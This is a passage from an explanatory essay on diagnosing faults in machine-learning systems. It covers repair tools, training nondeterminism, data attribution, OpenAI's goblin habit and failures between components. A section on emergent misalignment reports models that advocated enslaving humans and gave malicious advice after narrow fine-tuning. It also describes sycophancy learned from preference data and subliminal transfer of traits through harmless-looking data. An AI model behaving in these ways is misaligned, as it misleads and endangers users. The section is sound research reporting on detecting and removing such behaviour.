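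Humbatova and colleagues measured how common alternative repairs are. Starting from each broken model, they changed one setting at a time, trained every variant ten times and continued from the best five that performed no worse than before. They accepted any variant whose average performance matched or beat the known repair's. Within 48 hours per model, they found an average of 53 alternatives for the planted faults and 20 for the real ones, but none for 11 of the 33 models.

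Many of the alternatives differed greatly from the accepted repair. For one program from Stack Overflow, the 13 alternatives differed from it in an average of 9.5 out of 12 settings. Some of these seem more like redesigns than diagnoses. For example, training for twice as long can make up for a learning rate that is too low, but this doesn't show that the training time was at fault.

The scores improved when these repairs also counted as correct:

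| Tool | What it examines | Average recall | Average precision | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFD | 20 training runs | 0.55 | 0.32 | 278 seconds |
| Neuralint | Source code | 0.36 | 0.37 | 7 seconds |
| UMLAUT | Source code and one training run | 0.25 | 0.26 | 46 seconds |
| DeepDiagnosis | One training run | 0.21 | 0.30 | 33 seconds |

The paper's abstract gives DeepFD's precision as 0.37, but in the detailed results that figure covers only the real faults. The recall figures are generous because they use whichever accepted repair best matched the tool's answer. Even a tool that guessed at random would score better with dozens of accepted repairs to match.

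The results apply mainly to small networks with a simple structure. None of the tools can handle a custom loss function, and DeepFD trains 20 copies of the network, which would take an impractical amount of compute for a large language model. The comparison did not include AI coding agents, so it is weak evidence of how well the best method available today would do.

Looking beyond the model may help locate faults. Morovati and colleagues built a tool that records facts about the data and the software environment as well as the model, then applies rules to this information to rank possible faults. On 100 faulty programs, it identified data problems with 84% accuracy and mismatches between the libraries used for training and deployment with 100% accuracy. It was more accurate than four earlier tools on three of the six kinds of fault tested.

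### Is a working repair enough?

An engineer might object that finding the true fault doesn't matter in practice. If two changes both make the network work, she can pick the easier one. Some evidence supports her. Humbatova and colleagues mention an earlier comparison of automatic methods for repairing networks in which random search, which involves no diagnosis, did quite well.

She is right about the tomato network, because retraining takes minutes, the test photos represent the job well, and nobody else depends on her choice of settings.

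A working repair is not enough when the same defect can affect other networks. For example, a lower learning rate might happen to compensate for a data-preparation routine that fails to scale its inputs, but the next team to use the routine will have the same defect without the compensation. A working repair is also not enough when the test covers only part of the job, because two repaired networks can have the same test accuracy and behave differently elsewhere. And if one company chose the activation function and another chose the learning rate, the fact that changing either would have fixed the network does not show which company made the mistake.

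### Runs that do not repeat

An engineer has to make a failure happen again before testing a repair, and training makes this difficult. Training uses random numbers to set the starting weights and the order of the examples. The engineer can reuse the *seed*, the number from which the computer generates all the others, but the two runs can still produce different networks.

The remaining differences arise because computers round their results, which makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Graphics processors carry out many additions at once, and the order can change from run to run. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) describes 1,000 training runs of one small network that produced 1,000 different sets of weights. Forcing the additions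 into a fixed order removes this variation, but in that experiment it increased the training time from 0.18 to 0.48 seconds.

These tiny differences can grow during training until they affect accuracy. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) compared 50 same-seed runs of an image network with runs using different seeds, and attributed between 74% and 87% of the spread in scores to the processor's arithmetic. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) found that low-level software libraries can cause as much variation as changing all the starting weights.

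Overall accuracy can hide much of the variation between training runs. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) cites experiments by Pham and colleagues in which differences in hardware and software behaviour alone changed overall accuracy by up to 2.9%, but accuracy on a single class by up to 52.4%. Two training runs of a car's perception network could therefore have similar overall scores but perform very differently on bicycles.

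Random variation also makes it hard to tell whether a repair worked. In *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025), 80 training runs of one network on the same small set of images had an average accuracy of 58%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Suppose an engineer repairs a network with that much variation, retrains it once and sees accuracy rise by 4 points. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 3 × √2, or about 4.2 points, so the gain could easily be luck. A more reliable test would take 20 training runs, ten with the repair and ten without. The standard deviation of the difference between the two averages would then be 3 × √(2/10), or about 1.3 points, and a gain of 4 points would be convincing.

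Published faults are also hard to reproduce for more ordinary reasons. Humbatova and colleagues drew on a check of 490 faults from five research collections. Many of the faults lacked code, a fix or a link to the original report. Only 58 matched their original reports and had realistic training data, and only 18 of those failed and recovered consistently over 20 runs.

A finished network is easier to replay because its weights no longer change, but a large language model can still give different answers to the same question. A setting called *temperature* controls how much chance affects the choice of each *token* (a word or part of a word). At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token, so repeating a question should always produce the same answer. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) investigated why it often does not. The researchers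 sent the same request 1,000 times to a model with 235 billion weights. According to *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*, they got 80 different answers, which were identical for the first 102 tokens and then diverged.

Thinking Machines found that the same prompt can produce different answers mainly because the number of requests a server handles at once varies. Many engineers had blamed parallel additions finishing in an unpredictable order. A server groups requests into batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions for every request in it. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference in rounding can change which one is more probable, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different word. Willison (2025) quotes the study's point that this also happens on other kinds of processor.

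An investigator who has the model, the settings and the full text of a failed conversation may therefore be unable to reproduce the failure, because the answer also depended on how many other people were using the server at that moment. Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant operations so that batch size no longer mattered. The model then gave the same answer every time, but the change slowed it down by 61.5%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a later version for SGLang, a widely available program that runs language models, with an average slowdown of 34.35%. An operator has to accept the slowdown on every request, before anyone knows which one will need investigating.

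## Emergent behaviour and dependence on training data

In the 2019 survey of faults, developers found bad training data harder to track down and fix than any other kind of fault. A person can at least recognise a wrong label on sight, but training can also produce unintended behaviour that may come from thousands of examples that all look acceptable.

### Behaviour nobody specified

Emergent behaviour can arise in two ways. Training can give a network a *disposition*, a standing tendency to respond in a certain way, such as flattering the user. Components that each work as intended can also do something new once they are connected, as when two email accounts with automatic replies answer each other all night. An engineer can usually tell which has occurred by running the component alone on the same inputs. A model that has learned to flatter will still do so, but an email account will send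 one reply and stop if nothing answers it.

A learned disposition has no line of code behind it because of the way training builds up the weights. Each step subtracts a small correction, so with a constant step size η the finished weights are

w_final = w_start − η (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)

where g₁ is the gradient from the first batch of examples, g₂ the gradient from the next, and so on for all T steps. Almost every example leaves a small mark on almost every weight. An engineer cannot simply separate the marks afterwards, because each gradient depends on the weights that all the earlier steps produced. Without one early example, every later correction would have been slightly different.

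Suppose people compare 100,000 pairs of chatbot answers and prefer the more flattering one 53% of the time. No single choice is a mistake. An inspector who read 300 pairs would probably miss the pattern, because chance typically moves the figure by about 3 percentage points in a sample that small. Training on all 100,000 pairs could still make the model more flattering. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) cites a real case in which Blank and colleagues found sycophancy, the trait that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025, throughout a preference dataset. They could not filter it out without discarding much of the data.

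### What one example contributed

*Data attribution* is the study of how a model's behaviour depends on particular training examples. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) asked how a model's predictions would change if it had never seen a given example. The direct way to find out is to delete the example, retrain the model and compare predictions. Doing this for each of a million examples would take a million training runs, so they used *influence functions*, an older statistical tool, to estimate the result without retraining.

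Let z be a training example and z_test the case that went wrong. The estimated change in the loss on z_test after removing z is

change ≈ (1/n) ∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

- n is the number of training examples.
- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the training example, with one slope per weight. It measures how hard the example is still pulling on the weights, and it is close to zero if the network already fits the example well.
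- ∇L(z_test) is the same thing for the failed case, and measures how sensitive that case is to each weight. The raised T means that we multiply the two lists together entry by entry and add up the products.
- H, the *Hessian*, is a table of second derivatives of the average training loss. It measures how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from their current values, or roughly how firmly the data as a whole hold the weights in place. Using its inverse, H⁻¹, makes an example count for more when it pulls in a direction that the other data hardly constrain.

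A negative result means that removing z would reduce the loss on the failed case, so z is a suspect.

The formula only approximates the effect of removing an example, as a model with a single weight θ shows. Suppose the model predicts θ for every input and trains on the values 1, 2, 3 and 10 with the loss ½(θ − y)². Training sets θ to their average, 4. The gradient for the last example is 4 − 10 = −6 and the Hessian is 1, so the estimated change in θ from removing that example is −6/4 = −1.5, which would reduce θ to 2.5. Retraining without it gives 2. The estimate differs because the formula calculates the effect of very slightly reducing an example's contribution to the loss, then extrapolates linearly to complete removal. With 1,000 examples instead of four, the estimated change would be only 0.1% too small.

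The theory also assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss and that the loss is bowl-shaped, with one lowest point. Some simple models meet these conditions. Koh and Liang removed training examples from a simple classifier of handwritten digits and retrained it, and the actual changes closely matched the predicted ones.

Deep networks do not meet the conditions, and their influence estimates often match retraining poorly. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) divides the mismatch into five parts and attributes most of it to three. A deep network's loss has many low points, so retraining from a fresh start can reach a different one, while the formula describes a small move from the present weights. Engineers also add a constant to H to make it invertible, which in effect holds the weights near their present values.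 Developers usually stop training early, so a retrained network differs partly because it trained for longer. The other two parts, the errors from the straight-line estimate and from solving the equations approximately, were at least ten times smaller for most networks.

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are good at estimating roughly how a network would change if we removed a training example's effect while keeping the network's other predictions about the same. This is useful for finding mislabelled examples. However, an investigator usually wants to know whether the failure would have happened without the example, and influence functions do not reliably predict that for a deep network.

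Random variation between training runs also makes attribution harder. If two runs on the same data produce different networks, attribution can at best predict the average of many retrained networks. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids this by fixing the starting weights, the order of the data and every other source of chance, so that a given change to the training data can have only one result. It then works backwards through every training step to calculate the influence of the training data exactly.

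To test the method, they removed random 1% portions of the training data, retrained, and compared the real losses with the predicted ones. For a small image network, the correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. They also tested Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, during *fine-tuning*, a shorter round of training on a model that already works. The correlation was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing.

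These are the best results so far for predicting the effect of removing data, but the method takes about three to five times as much computation as the original training for each failure investigated. That may be practical for a fine-tuning run, but rarely for the full training of a large model. The predictions also get worse as more data is removed, and the method requires a training procedure in which small changes to the data have smooth effects. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation needed to explain many failures by tracing weighted combinations of them in a single backward pass. They tested this on a small image network and a language model with 92 million weights.

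### Two identical mistakes

Even perfect predictions about single examples can miss the cause of a failure. Suppose a car's perception network chooses between "pedestrian" and "cyclist". Its training data contains two identical images of a woman pushing a bicycle, both wrongly labelled "cyclist", and on the road the network makes the same mistake. An engineer retrains it without one or both of the images, with these (invented) results:

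| Wrong copies in the training data | Probability of "cyclist" | Output | Loss on this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.95 | Cyclist | 3.0 |
| One | 0.90 | Cyclist | 2.3 |
| None | 0.20 | Pedestrian | 0.2 |

Removing only one copy leaves the output unchanged, but removing both corrects the error. An engineer who applied the counterfactual test to each image in turn would therefore conclude that no image was responsible.

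Measuring the loss instead of the output helps a little, because removing one copy lowers the loss by 0.7. But influence functions estimate the effect of removing both copies by adding their individual effects, so even if they were exactly right about each copy, they would predict a drop of 1.4, half of the true 2.8.

Testing the effect of removing each pair of images would solve this case, but a million images form about 500 billion pairs. Software can easily find exact copies, but it is harder to find a thousand different photographs that share a labelling mistake, for example because a data vendor told its staff to label anyone with a bicycle as a cyclist. An engineer who suspects this would do better to remove all of one vendor's images at once.

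Tracing what a language model has learned back to its training documents also becomes harder when many documents state the same fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with four billion weights on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. When one document stated each fact, TRAK, a widely used attribution method, ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. When 50 documents stated each fact, fewer than 10% of them appeared in its top 50. The corresponding figures for EK-FAC, an approximate influence function, were 70% and 45%.

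Part of the reason is that the gradient of the usual loss contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the right word, so the gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident. At p = 0.99, it is a hundred times smaller than it would be without that factor, so the documents from which the model learned a fact best can leave the weakest signal. Standard methods also average over a whole document when only a few words state the fact. Yu and colleagues dropped the shrinking factor and counted only the highest-scoring words, which raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

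A simple search for matching words also did well in this test because the invented names were so distinctive. Finding a document that states a fact also does not prove that removing that document would change the answer. But on another benchmark that did involve retraining, dropping the shrinking factor improved three attribution methods, one of them nearly fivefold.

### Where the goblins came from

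OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains, using little of this mathematics, why the company's models kept mentioning goblins. It is the clearest published account of how a strange habit arose in a commercial language model.

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times asked for it to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. This did not seem alarming, so OpenAI did not pursue it until GPT-5.4, when both staff and users noticed a bigger rise.

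OpenAI then looked at where the word "goblin" appeared. ChatGPT let users pick a personality, and the one called "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The word was therefore about 78 times as common per response with the Nerdy personality as without it. If the model had picked up a fashion from the internet, the mentions would have been spread more evenly across personalities.

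The instructions for that personality asked for playful language, which partly explained the habit but not why it grew from one model to the next. OpenAI suspected *reinforcement learning*, in which a scoring system gives each of the model's answers a reward and training makes high-reward answers more likely. OpenAI used Codex, its coding tool, to compare answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style was higher for answers with either word in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

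OpenAI had applied this reward only under the Nerdy instructions, but goblins were turning up without them. Tracking both conditions over the course of training showed mentions rising by nearly the same proportion in each. OpenAI also describes a loop that can spread such a habit further. Some rewarded answers contain the tic, the model produces it more often, and developers then reuse the model's answers as examples for fine-tuning. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many goblins and gremlins, as well as suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

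OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, about four months after first measuring the habit. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone knew the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy personality. For Codex, OpenAI resorted to instructing the model to avoid such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The disposition was still in the weights, and OpenAI published a command for users who wanted to restore the goblin mentions.

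The evidence that the reward caused the habit is strong but circumstantial. Mentions of goblins fell after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, which shows that the personality's instructions prompted the habit but not that the reward created it. OpenAI does not report training the same model without the reward to see whether the mentions disappeared, and it does not explain why the reward favoured creatures.

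The investigators also had advantages that many others would lack. A computer could count mentions of goblins, which were concentrated in one product feature. OpenAI also held the users' conversations, the reward scores and the training data. A company that had only bought access to the model could have counted the mentions in its own product, but could not have examined other users' conversations, the reward scores or the training data.

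Automatic attribution might not have worked as well here. Nautiyal tested it on a small language model, using reinforcement learning to strengthen a planted habit of answering one nonsense word with another. In a closely matched earlier experiment, retraining without the rewarded answers had weakened the habit, while removing the same number of other answers had no effect, so the rewarded answers had helped cause it. The attribution methods picked out the right training steps more than four times as often as chance, but so did a ranking by gradient size alone, which used no information about the habit. The methods had mostly detected when the model was learning and could not identify which answers taught it the habit.

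*Where do LLM values come from* mentions that Anthropic also traced some of Claude's false statements to certain datasets, from which the model had picked up details of fictional scenarios about misaligned AI.

### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on one narrow task can change its behaviour elsewhere in dangerous ways. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a language model fine-tuned to write insecure code also advocated enslaving humans and gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code. They called this *emergent misalignment*. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, experts surveyed in advance failed to predict the result.

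Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, reproduced the effect in four openly available models with 7 to 27 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful advice in medicine, law or security, and trained a comparison model on good advice from the same field. They then asked each model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each. Another AI model scored the answers from 0 to 100, and an answer counted as misaligned if it was reasonably coherent but scored below 30 for alignment. The models trained on bad advice gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, compared with at most 0.4% for the comparison models.

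Vetter and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, as in AuditBench, to find what had changed in the models' internal features. They followed Wang and colleagues, who had found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o and shown that adjusting it controlled the misalignment. In all four models, fine-tuning on bad advice had strengthened features related to sarcasm, manipulation and attempts to unlock an "evil" version of the assistant, and weakened features related to refusal and safety.

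To test whether these features caused the misalignment or were only side effects, the researchers changed them directly. Strengthening one feature in a well-behaved Gemma 3 model made 62% of its answers misaligned, a higher rate than any of the fine-tuning had produced. Weakening such features in misaligned models, or strengthening the safety features, reduced the rate to about 1% in the best cases. Changing features chosen at random almost never caused coherent misalignment.

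This is good evidence that the features control the behaviour, though only a fifth of the candidates could induce it, and those that induced it most strongly did not always reverse it. It also means that an investigator could locate the fault in either the harmful advice or the feature that the advice strengthened, since changing either can prevent the misaligned answers.

The features do not explain why a model learns to behave badly in general when it could learn only to give bad medical advice. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that models can learn the narrow behaviour, but that the general one is more stable and more efficient. If so, training on bad medical advice can produce bad answers on unrelated subjects, and an engineer who searches the training data for the subject of the failure may miss the data that caused it.

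### Removing the data

Emergent misalignment is a convenient test for attribution, because researchers can mix harmful examples with harmless ones and know which are which. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. They used several methods to rank the examples, removed the top half each time and retrained:

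| How they chose what to remove | Share of harmful examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0% | 18.7% |
| At random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC influence estimate | 71% | 12.2% |
| Similarity of changes in internal values | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe (a simple classifier of internal values) | 76% | 2.7% |
| AI judge that read each example | 97% | 0.0% |
| Known source of each example | 100% | 0.0% |

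Filtering by estimated influence removed slightly more harmful examples than filtering by changes in internal values, but it left twice as much misalignment. Some harmful examples evidently contribute more to misalignment than others.

One weakness of standard influence functions is that they start from a single answer and tend to find training examples that share its wording. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo et al., 2026) gives the example of a misaligned model that recommended violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks and privacy. The standard method pointed to training data about legal terms, tax relief and food. The paper's method instead measures influence on a direction in the model's activations that represents "evil", and it pointed to data about crime and conspiracy theories. Removing the examples this method ranked highest reduced misalignment more than removing the standard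 method's top-ranked examples. A much simpler version was 20 times faster, but sometimes failed when the training data, such as maths problems with mistakes, was far removed from the behaviour.

Attribution has also worked on a fault that nobody planted. OLMo 2 is an open language model whose developers released its training data and intermediate versions. During *preference training*, a late stage in which each example pairs an accepted answer with a rejected one, the model began to comply with some harmful requests that it had previously refused. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) examined these requests. The researchers fed the model's old and new answers into the version from before this stage and recorded how its internal values differed between the two. They then ranked the training pairs by how closely the difference between the accepted and rejected answers matched the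 direction of this change. In many of the top-ranked pairs, the accepted answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected answer refused.

Removing the 30,000 top-ranked pairs out of 378,000 and retraining reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%. Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in top-ranked pairs reduced it by 78%, with a small loss in maths ability, which suggests that many of the labels were reversed. Twenty AI models had written the answers in the dataset, and leaving out the answers from the four worst reduced the behaviour by 84%. Removing whole sources worked better than removing or swapping individual pairs, as one would expect if many examples shared the same mistake. Searching the whole dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for an AI judge.

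Rosser and Lee had much less success tracing ordinary behaviours to training examples. They fine-tuned a version of OLMo 3 on 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviours that seemed to result, including using bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. For every behaviour except refusing harmful requests, removing the 10% of examples that their methods ranked highest generally reduced the behaviour no more than removing 10% at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained phrases like "your feelings are valid", yet the model kept using them. Removing all bold formatting from the training data did not reduce the share of answers with bold text.

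Training only on coding problems produced most of the same habits, although refusal did not increase. Rosser and Lee suspect that an earlier stage of training had already given the model a typical chatbot character, which almost any conversational data could then bring out. As with the two identical images, the examples can stand in for one another, but here there are thousands of them. Removing a few thousand changes little because the rest are enough to produce the same habits.

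Their experiment was small, and the fine-tuned model gave a usable answer only about half the time, compared with 98% for the published version of OLMo 3. Some of the differences they measured may therefore have come from the model learning to answer questions at all. But other researchers have had similar problems. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes several recent studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the effects of reweighting or removing data.

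Judging by these successes, attribution seems to work best when a limited set of examples teaches a behaviour that the rest of the data does not. The harmful compliance that Goodfire studied and the refusals that Rosser and Lee studied both concern when a model should refuse, which particular examples probably teach quite directly. The planted misalignment came from a single, known source. An investigator cannot know in advance whether her case is like these.

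### Data that looks harmless

Checking examples before training can miss bad data, even though an AI judge that read the examples did best in Rosser and Lee's test. The creators of the harmful-advice datasets used in Vetter and colleagues' experiment had already removed answers that were openly harmful or that safety classifiers flagged as dangerous, but the remaining answers still misaligned all four models.

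Vetter and colleagues also found that text that looks like an obvious cause of misalignment may not be one. They searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the misalignment features, and found stories about villains, domination and harmful AI. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably misalign a model, but training on questions and answers that an AI model had written from the same content did. The format or the machine-written phrasing must therefore have mattered as well as the subject. A filter based only on subject would have removed the less harmful documents along with the more harmful questions and answers.

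The most extreme case is *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. In an experiment by Cloud and colleagues, a model that preferred owls generated lists of numbers. Another copy of the same underlying model was trained on those lists and came to prefer owls too.

The way training works partly explains this. A training example changes a network's weights through a gradient, which depends on the current weights as well as the text. Numbers written by a nearly identical network can therefore push the weights towards that network's other behaviours, even though a reader sees only numbers. OpenAI could search its data for "goblin", but a search for "owl" would find nothing in these lists of numbers, and an AI judge would have no reason to reject them. Knowing which model wrote the data would help more.

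Screening can still catch many problems. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes a method for finding the concepts that separate preferred answers from rejected ones in preference data, so that people can decide before training which of them the model should learn. The method exposed unwanted patterns in existing datasets and reduced unintended learning. Because it looks for patterns across many pairs, it could reveal a slight preference for flattery that no single pair would show. But it depends on people recognising bad patterns, and the owl lists contain no pattern that a person would connect with owls.

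## Failures that arise between components

A network with sound training data and good test results can still make a product worse because of how it fits with the components around it. An engineer who looks for the fault in that network or its data will find nothing wrong.

### Changing anything changes everything

Programmers usually try to give each part of a program one job and a narrow boundary, so that they can change one part without disturbing the rest. Sculley, Holt and colleagues, in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), argued from their experience at Google that machine learning erodes these boundaries. A model combines all its input signals, so changing one can alter how much the model relies on each of the others. They called this entanglement and summarised it as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Changes to training settings or the choice of data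 can have the same effect. Components also become entangled when one learns from another's output.

Suppose a car's detector overstates every distance by 2 metres. A second network, the planner, decides when to brake. Engineers trained it on the detector's output, with the true distances as the right answers, so it learned to subtract 2 metres. For a pedestrian 30 metres ahead, the possible combinations are:

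| Detector | Planner | Distance the planner acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Overstates by 2 m | Subtracts 2 m | 30 m |
| Correct | Subtracts 2 m | 28 m |
| Overstates by 2 m | Subtracts nothing | 32 m |
| Correct | Subtracts nothing | 30 m |

The original pair works. If an engineer corrects the detector alone, the car brakes as if the pedestrian were 2 metres closer than she is. (If the detector had understated distances, the same correction would make the car brake too late.)

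Testing the detector by itself would mislead the engineer, because the updated version, which causes the failure in the car, passes the test that the old version fails. Undoing the update fixes the failure, so the counterfactual test identifies the update as the cause, but retraining the planner would also fix it. Nobody designed the planner to subtract 2 metres, so that behaviour is undocumented.

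Sculley and colleagues warn about this situation, especially where one team owns a signal and another team owns the model that uses it. The first team may not know that the second exists, because people can start using a model's output without telling anyone. Teams also create these dependencies deliberately. When they need a slightly different model, they may train a small one to correct the output of an existing one, then another to correct the result. The stack can reach an "improvement deadlock", where making any single model more accurate makes the whole system worse. Engineers can partly remedy these problems by supplying the old version of a signal until they have checked everything that depends on it, but the old version may go out of date in the meantime, and somebody has to maintain both.

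### When retraining is not enough

Retraining the planner on the corrected detector's output would remove the 2-metre error. But Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, show that a better component can make a system worse even after engineers retrain everything that depends on it. They call this a *self-defeating improvement*. Let v be the upstream model, such as the detector, and w the downstream model that uses its output. Engineers replace v with v′ and retrain w to get w′. The improvement is self-defeating if

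loss(v′) ≤ loss(v), but loss(w′) > loss(w)

To explain how this can happen, they divide the gap between the downstream model and the best possible one into three parts, any of which can grow:

- *Upstream error* is what remains even if the downstream model makes the best possible use of its input. An image network might get better at telling cats from dogs by representing all dogs alike, which would make it less useful to a model that sorts dogs by breed.
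- *Approximation error* arises when the downstream model is too simple. If it can only separate two classes with a straight line, it may do worse on more accurate inputs that need a curve.
- *Estimation error* arises when the downstream model has too little training data. In one illustration, six examples were enough to find a good boundary with the old inputs, but the improved inputs needed a more complicated boundary that six examples could not pin down.

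When several models feed one decision, improving one of them can make the decision worse. Suppose three networks classify ten images by majority vote. The first is wrong on images 1, 2 and 3, the second on 4 and 5, and the third on 6 and 7. No two are wrong on the same image, so the vote is always right. An engineer then replaces the first network with a more accurate one that is wrong only on images 4 and 6. The second network is also wrong on image 4 and the third on image 6, so the vote is now wrong on both.

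Wu and colleagues also found self-defeating improvements in a realistic system that detects cars and pedestrians from pairs of camera images. They accept that a better upstream model often helps the models downstream. An engineer therefore cannot assume that an improvement to one model will help or harm the system, and has to test the whole system after each change.

### Repairing a captioning system by hand

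Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, simulated specific repairs to the components of a machine-learning system and measured how much each would improve the whole. They wanted to show designers which repairs would help most. Earlier researchers had replaced components with people to see how much each component's flaws affected the system. Nushi and colleagues studied a system that captions photographs in three stages. A visual detector lists words for what is in the picture, with a score for each. A language model, which has no access to the picture, turns the words into 500 likely captions. A reranker then compares the captions with the picture and picks one.

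One photograph received the caption "A blender sitting on top of a cake", although it showed no blender. All three components of the captioning system contributed to the mistake. The detector listed "blender" with a score of 0.57, the language model built an odd sentence around the word, and the reranker chose that sentence despite the detector's low score.

To find out which component was most worth improving, the researchers paid people online to simulate an improved version of each. These workers corrected the detector's word lists, removed captions that were clumsy or made no sense, or chose the best of the reranker's top ten. The researchers fed the corrected output back into the system, ran the later components on it, and had workers rate the resulting captions. In effect, they applied the counterfactual test to a whole component at a time. The full set of repairs on 1,000 photographs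 cost $1,850.

| Component repaired | Satisfactory captions | Gain relative to no repair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 18% |
| Language model | 59.3% | 3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 27% |
| All three | 86.9% | 50% |

The system's designers had expected a better detector to help more than a better reranker. But the reranker comes last, so it can make up for earlier mistakes as long as one of its ten candidates is good, which was true for 80.8% of the photographs.

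Some repairs made captions worse. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses next to a keyboard, the detector wrongly listed "computer", and the original caption put the bear on top of a computer. After workers corrected the list, the new caption described a person in glasses holding a teddy bear, because the language model gave a low probability to bears in glasses and added a person. Correcting only the detector's words for activities lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%. This drop is small enough to be chance, but the individual pictures show how a repair can cause one.

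On average, however, the repairs hardly interfered with one another. They added 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 percentage points when made separately, a total of 27.5, and 29.1 when made together. The averages were therefore a good guide to where the designers should focus, even though entanglement made it hard to say which component had caused the error in a particular caption.

The workers' corrections were probably better than any upgrade the designers could have built. The method also works only if people can read what the components pass to each other. Workers can correct a list of words, but not the long lists of unlabelled numbers that many neural networks exchange.

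*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) explains why blame is easier to assign in ordinary software by comparing the captioning system with a program that calculates a person's taxable income, then the deductions, and then prints a tax return. Each part of the tax program produces output that is either right or wrong for the input it received. If the deductions are wrong only because the income was wrong, the fault is in the income calculation. Repairing that calculation may expose a fault that already existed in another part. This reasoning does not apply to the captioning system, because a language model that receives the word "blender" has no single correct output.

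Failures between components also occur in ordinary software. Telephone engineers learned decades ago that call forwarding and call waiting can each work properly and still conflict when the line is busy, because both are designed to handle the incoming call. Even so, an engineer can usually write down what each feature should do and then decide which should take priority.

### Scoring components automatically

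Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026), in *SETA*, try to measure each component's part in a failure without knowing the right output for any of them. They rely on *metamorphic relations*, which are rules about how an output may change when the input changes. For example, adding artificial fog to a photograph may hide some objects, but it should not create new ones. Their method has five steps:

1. Run the system on an image and record which components ran and what each produced.
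2. Distort the image, for instance with fog, snow or blur, and run the system again.
3. Check whether each component obeyed its rules.
4. Count the run as a system failure if any component broke a rule. For each component i, calculate the share of failures in which it did so:

 FCᵢ = (failures in which component i broke a rule) / (all failures)

5. Divide each component's figure by the total for all components, so that the final scores add up to 1.

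The tests used a vision system for railway maintenance vehicles. A detector finds objects such as signs and signals, and passes some of them to five small classifiers, one of which reads speed limits. Only two of the classifiers ran during the tests. The detector had the highest score under all ten distortions reported. In fog it scored 0.45, compared with 0.30 for the speed-sign classifier and 0.10 for the main-signal classifier.

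These scores are hard to interpret. The definition requires a total of 1, but the fog scores add up to 0.85 and the scores for one kind of image noise add up to only about 0.10. More seriously, the published procedure also adds to a classifier's count when the classifier ran on the original image but not on the distorted one. If fog makes the detector miss a speed sign, the speed-sign classifier never runs, yet the procedure attributes part of the detector's mistake to it.

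As a check, Chowdhury and D'Souza used the method to estimate the accuracy of three image classifiers that work together, and the estimates were within 2 percentage points of the true figures. It picked the wrong classifier as the least accurate, but the true gap between the bottom two was only 0.16 points. The classifiers do not take input from one another, so the check did not test how errors spread. Chowdhury and D'Souza describe their work as an early effort and say that a high score shows association with failure rather than cause. The captioning experiment gives better evidence of cause because the researchers changed each component and ran the system again.

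### Three bugs at once

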